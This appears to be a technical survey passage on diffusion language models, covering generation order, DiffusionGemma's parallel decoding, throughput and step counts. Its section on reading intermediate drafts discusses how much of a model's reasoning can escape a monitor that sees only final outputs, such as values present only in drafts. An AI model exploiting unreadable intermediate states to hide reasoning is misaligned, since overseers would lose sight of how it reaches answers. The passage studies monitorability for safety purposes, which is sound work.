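In principle, a diffusion model can fill in a text in any order and let later words shape earlier ones. Part of the argument that diffusion models allow finer control depends on whether trained models do this. In 2026, several groups checked this by recording models step by step as they ran, and others measured how quality and speed change with the number of denoising steps and users.

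### Which blanks masked models fill first

The usual measure of order is Kendall's τ. For every pair of tokens in an output, it asks whether the left or the right one was settled first:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of tokens, C counts the pairs in which the left token settled first, and D counts the pairs in which the right token did. Strict left-to-right decoding gives τ = 1, and a random order gives about 0. If four tokens settle in the order first, third, second, fourth, one of the six pairs is reversed and τ is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

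*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* applies this measure to the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0-flash on 58 benchmarks. The model writes its blocks from left to right by design, so only the order inside each block is informative. On mathematics, reasoning and code, τ was above 0.8, so more than nine pairs in ten settled from left to right. τ was lower on agent tasks and language understanding. In the last block of an answer, τ dropped on every kind of task because the model tended to place the end marker first and then fill in the words before it.

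In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) measured decoding order on HumanEval, with the models filling one blank per step. Depending on the model, the left token came first in 88% to 97% of all token pairs, but in only 58% to 66% of directly neighboring pairs, which is close to the 50% expected from a random order. The models seem to work within a region that moves steadily rightward, filling the blanks inside it in almost any order.

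Their own models, which they converted from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, fill blanks in much the same order as LLaDA. Three quarters of the layers in their models are recurrent and can pass information only from left to right, whereas every layer in LLaDA can pass it in both directions. The order alone is therefore weak evidence of how much a network uses the words to the right.

LLaDA's sampler, designed by Nie and colleagues, partly causes the drift because it first fills the blanks that the model predicts with the highest confidence. These are usually next to finished text, and at the start the only finished text is the prompt, on the left.

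Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*, add a second cause, positional uncertainty. Suppose a network is 80% sure that a program needs a "return" somewhere in the next few lines, but spreads that probability evenly over four positions, so each gets only 20%. A continuation of the current line with a probability of 60% is then decoded first, although the network is more confident that the "return" is needed. Earlier work attributed this to the left-to-right order of the training text, but Kim, Kim and colleagues doubt that this is enough to explain it for Python, where a program often has no single natural order.

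Researchers also tested whether decoding order affects the resulting program. Dream and several related 7-billion-parameter models wrote Python programs in three orders: one set by confidence rules, one strictly left to right, and one random. The researchers parsed each program into a tree of branches, loops and assignments, and compared it with the most similar of 32 left-to-right programs for the same problem. Programs written with confidence rules were much closer to the left-to-right ones than programs written in random order were. Random order produced correct programs with a different structure, which the confidence rules mostly missed.

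With confidence-based sampling, masked diffusion models write long answers in mathematics and code in nearly left-to-right order. The small departures from that order seem to help, because Kim, Kim and colleagues got fewer valid programs from strict left-to-right decoding than from the confidence rules. On Sudoku, LLaDA2.0-flash tended to fill the easiest cells first, wherever they were. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (Sun, Wen and Wang, 2025) concludes that masked generation is essentially autoregressive, and Sahoo and colleagues write that confidence-based sampling "effectively collapses" to left-to-right order. Both claims are too strong as general statements.

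Changing the model can also make the decoding order more flexible. Kim, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to insert tokens between existing ones, so placing a word early doesn't fix its final position. The model moved back and forth between parts of a program as it wrote. It beat the original model on HumanEval when each had 16 attempts per problem, and the two were about level overall with a single attempt.

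### DiffusionGemma settles tokens in large batches

DiffusionGemma differs from these models in two ways that matter here. It repairs random tokens instead of filling masks, and it settles many tokens per step. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded which positions its sampler accepted at each step in 600 outputs, 100 for each of six kinds of task. (They describe the model as masked, but Google's report is clear that it uses random tokens.)

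In the table, τ is Kendall's measure adjusted for ties, since tokens accepted in the same step have no order relative to each other. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the approximate share of pairs in which the left token came first, among pairs that settled in different steps.

| Task | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs accepted in the same step | τ | Left token first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
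| GSM8K (mathematics) | 25.5 | 28% | 0.51 | 80% |
| HumanEval (code) | 23.0 | 49% | 0.43 | 80% |
| MBPP (code) | 19.8 | 19% | 0.60 | 84% |
| Short factual questions | 5.8 | 50% | 0.46 | 83% |
| Open-ended requests | 12.6 | 11% | 0.50 | 77% |
| JSON | 8.5 | 72% | −0.04 | 46% |

On five of the six tasks, the model tends to decode from left to right, with about 80% of pairs in order, compared with 88% to 97% for the masked models. It shows no such preference on JSON. The required format determines most of a JSON answer, so the sampler can settle the brackets and field names together, wherever they appear.

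Asaria and colleagues compared these values with those of an artificial process that finishes 16 tokens at a time from left to right. It scores 0.94 to 0.96 on the four tasks with longer answers, far above the real model. On the short factual questions it scores only 0.41, below the real model's 0.46, so the low τ there does not indicate disorder. When they grouped neighboring tokens and measured the order of the groups, τ for mathematics rose from 0.59 with groups of 4 to 0.91 with groups of 64. Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern of local disorder within an overall left-to-right order.

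In 380 of the 600 outputs, the sampler also accepted at least one token and later replaced it with noise. The average output had 7.5 such reversals. The model therefore revises its choices in practice, but these counts don't show how often a reversal corrected a mistake.

If a masked model settles tokens mostly from left to right, it has less of an advantage in steering toward a property of the whole text, but infilling is unaffected. The fixed words to the right of a gap are visible from the first step, so the order in which the model fills the gap doesn't matter. A classifier used for steering, however, would have to judge a finished beginning followed by blanks, which is hardly more than FUDGE's classifier has with an AR model. DiffusionGemma's draft has provisional words to the end of the block, which gives a classifier more to judge if the draft can be read.

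### Reading the intermediate drafts

Engineers can steer or stop a generation halfway only if they can tell what its intermediate state means. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examines whether they can do so for DiffusionGemma. The model's draft consists of ordinary tokens, but the model also passes a self-conditioning vector for each position from one step to the next. This vector is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the network has just predicted. It can therefore carry a high probability for "Paris" and a lower one for "Lyon" into the next step, while the draft shows one word or a random token at that position.

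To measure how much reasoning could go unseen, Engels and colleagues calculated the opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent computations that passes through no readable state. An autoregressive model's chain ends whenever it writes a token. The upper bound for Gemma 4 is 21,235 operations. For DiffusionGemma, it is 608,016, or 28.6 times as many, if everything between the first and the 48th step is unreadable, but only 23,571, or 1.1 times as many, if the states between steps are readable.

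They therefore tested whether the states are readable. First they removed almost everything from the vectors, keeping only the tokens with a probability of at least 3% at each position. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed at the level of the unmodified model, so the model doesn't need the rest. Then they examined the remaining tokens on 800 real user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% were the final token at that position, a final token from up to ten positions away, or a word similar to one of these. Most of the information passed between steps thus consists of guesses at the finished text.

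Engels and colleagues also had a second model read outputs from DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 and infer facts about how each had reached its answer, such as whether a change to the prompt had influenced it. The two were about equally easy to monitor. However, these outputs ran over many blocks, and each block can build on earlier ones only through finished text. The test provides little evidence about reasoning within a single block, which could be less visible.

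In one case study of a single block, the model was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step it predicted that every position beyond 55 would be empty, and the finished answer had 50 tokens. Summing the probabilities that each position is empty gives an estimate of the answer's length. Over a range of requested lengths, this estimate was close after one step and almost exact after three. In principle, an operator who wanted a shorter answer could intervene before the model had settled on any words, though nobody has tested this.

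In another case the model had to count the square numbers between 400 and 800 and give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 its leading answer was 9. By step 7 the reasoning had formed and the answer was 8. Engels and colleagues call the 9 a mistake, but it is correct if one counts 400, which is 20². The example still shows later words changing an earlier one. Sometimes the model kept an early answer that its own reasoning contradicted, most often when a new answer would have had a different length and shifted all the following words.

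The hardest case for an operator was a number sequence in which the model had to write "Gold" in place of a 3 at the end of a number. DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was necessary for the answer but does not appear in it, so a monitor would have to read the drafts to see it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that reading every draft makes monitoring slower and more expensive.

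They chose these cases for being striking and did not count how often such behavior occurs. They also report that the model often writes the core of a program before the variables and comments above it, which fits the loose order that Asaria and colleagues measured for code. The readability may also be specific to this model, whose self-conditioning vector is built from token embeddings. A different design, or much more reinforcement learning, could produce states that no longer correspond to words.

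### The number of steps as a setting

An autoregressive model needs one pass per token, whereas the user of a diffusion model can choose the number of passes. With fewer passes, the model fills in more tokens at once, so mismatches like "New Angeles" become more likely.

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* sets a limit of 48 steps per block, but the sampler usually stops earlier, after about 12 on average. Harder tasks take more steps, with 9.1 on GSM8K and 17.1 on programming contests. Easy text also takes fewer steps in masked models. In LLaDA2.0-flash, the tokens that settled together were mostly line breaks, punctuation and stock phrases, and correct answers took fewer steps for their length than wrong ones. Very fast generation can also mean that the output is stuck in repetition, since such outputs settled five to seven times as many tokens per step as normal ones.

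Sahoo and colleagues mapped the exchange of quality for speed across AR models and three kinds of diffusion, using the models from their scaling experiments:

1. For each method they took the best model at each of the five training budgets.
2. Each model wrote 1,000 texts without a prompt. They repeated this with different numbers of steps for the diffusion models and timed the generation on one H100.
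3. Llama 2 7B, a separate AR model, scored the texts by perplexity.
4. For each target perplexity between 40 and 200, they calculated the number of steps each model would need, and recorded the highest speed that each method could reach.

The autoregressive models produced the best text overall and were the best choice below 200 tokens per second. Duo, a uniform-state diffusion model, produced the best text from 200 to 400 tokens per second and above 600, because it can correct its errors and so works well with few steps. Eso-LM, a masked diffusion model that can use a KV cache, was best between 400 and 600. Plain masked diffusion had the best likelihood of the three diffusion models but was not the best choice at any speed.

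The models were small, and a perplexity of 40 to 200 indicates rough text, so the exact boundaries probably won't hold for large models. The ranking is still a warning that a better likelihood doesn't guarantee better text at a given speed. When the same group's 1.7-billion-parameter models wrote GSM8K answers without parallel filling, one token per step for a single user, all four methods ran at 24.6 to 25.6 tokens per second.

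### Equal computation at inference

Khalil and Kundu (2026), in *Task-Dependent Inference-Compute Scaling Frontiers*, compared Qwen2.5 with Dream and LLaDA at equal generation compute rather than equal generation time. They let each model make more attempts as the compute budget grew. The result depended heavily on the task.

For problems with many simultaneous constraints, Khalil and Kundu counted each one as solved if any attempt was correct. Qwen2.5 leveled off at about 31%, while the diffusion models reached 98.7%. Khalil and Kundu attribute this to the autoregressive model committing early to wrong values. On GSM8K, where they scored the most common answer among the attempts, Qwen2.5 reached 97.1% and was more than ten times as efficient per operation as the diffusion models.

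The split agrees with the measurements of decoding order. In a puzzle the easiest cell can be anywhere, and masked models do fill it first. In a word problem each step depends on the previous one, so the models work mostly from left to right anyway, while still computing passes over the whole text. The comparison counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which favors varied guesses and assumes that something can check them. Checking is easy for a puzzle but hard for most requests. Counting operations favors the AR model, because its KV cache saves operations, and doesn't reflect a diffusion model's ability to use chip capacity that would otherwise be idle. For one user, the gap in seconds may be much smaller than the gap in operations.

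### Speed for one user

DiffusionGemma's main rival for speed is Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. The text is as good as if the large model had generated it alone, but takes fewer passes through the large model.

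The table gives the single-request speeds reported in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, averaged over seven benchmarks, with thinking turned on for models that support it.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, one token at a time | one H100 | 1.0 | 204 |
| Gemma 4 26B, speculative decoding | one H100 | 1.4 | 303 |
| DiffusionGemma 26B | one H100 | 19.7 | 1,479 |
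| Nemotron diffusion 14B | one H100 | 1.8 | 49 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash 100B | eight B200s | 4.6 | 375 |
| Mercury 2, high reasoning setting | Inception's servers | unknown | 600 |

Only the first three rows share the same hardware and number format. Among them, DiffusionGemma is 7 times as fast as plain Gemma 4 and nearly 5 times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding. Because its answers are also shorter, an average answer takes about 3 seconds instead of 24.

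The speed lead over speculative decoding could shrink. The same report lists the best speculative methods at 3 to 6 tokens per pass, while Gemma 4 got only 1.4. At 3 to 6 tokens per pass, Gemma 4 would write at most about 600 to 1,200 tokens per second and keep its higher scores.

One pass through DiffusionGemma handles 256 positions and takes 3.2 times as much GPU time as a pass that produces one token. The largest part of the extra time comes from the mixture-of-experts layers. A single token uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, but a block of 256 tokens uses about 84, all of which the chip has to load. A network without experts would avoid this extra loading. Short answers are less efficient because they leave much of the block empty. On IFEval with thinking off, answers averaged 239 tokens and speed fell to 732 tokens per second.

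### Speed for many users

The advantage disappears when one chip serves many people. In the DiffusionGemma Team's test, Gemma 4 with speculative decoding produced more total tokens once there were around 32 simultaneous requests.

Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, which compares LLaDA and LLaMA3, both with 8 billion parameters. Their analysis uses an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a chip that can perform about 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, somewhat fewer than the H100. To write a token, an AR model reads all its weights, at two bytes each, and performs about two operations per weight. That is one operation per byte, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory and uses about half a percent of its computing capacity.

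Serving more requests together or using longer blocks fills the idle capacity, according to Wang and colleagues' estimates for the H100. In the analysis of *CDLM* (2025), the bottleneck for block diffusion shifts from memory to computation at about 256 positions in total, for example 8 requests with blocks of 32 tokens, while memory still limits an AR model at 128 requests. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) reports that once computation is the bottleneck, serving more requests together doesn't raise a block diffusion model's total speed.

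Kim, Hooper and colleagues found the same pattern on an A100 with short prompts and answers of 128 tokens. LLaMA3's total speed kept rising up to 16 requests, while LLaDA with blocks of 32 leveled off at around 8, at a much lower speed. LLaDA was slow partly because they gave it as many steps as tokens. Using fewer steps would raise its maximum speed, and they call this the most important improvement for open diffusion models. Caching finished blocks made LLaDA two to three times as fast as processing the whole text at every step, but it was still slower than LLaMA3.

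Even with that improvement, DiffusionGemma produces less text than an AR model at high load because it does more computation per finished token. It processes 256 positions per pass and finishes about 20 tokens, or about 13 positions per token, while an AR model processes about one. The extra computation adds little time while the chip is mostly waiting for memory, but it lowers throughput once enough requests arrive to keep the chip busy.

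The crossover at 32 depends on the test setup. The DiffusionGemma Team used prompts of 4,096 tokens and had not yet tuned its software for many simultaneous requests. With much longer prompts, an AR model spends most of its time reading each request's own KV cache, which other requests can't share, so serving more requests together helps it less. A diffusion model reads the cache once for every 20 tokens instead of once per token. The team expects this to favor diffusion in agent tasks with long histories, but has not measured speed on them.
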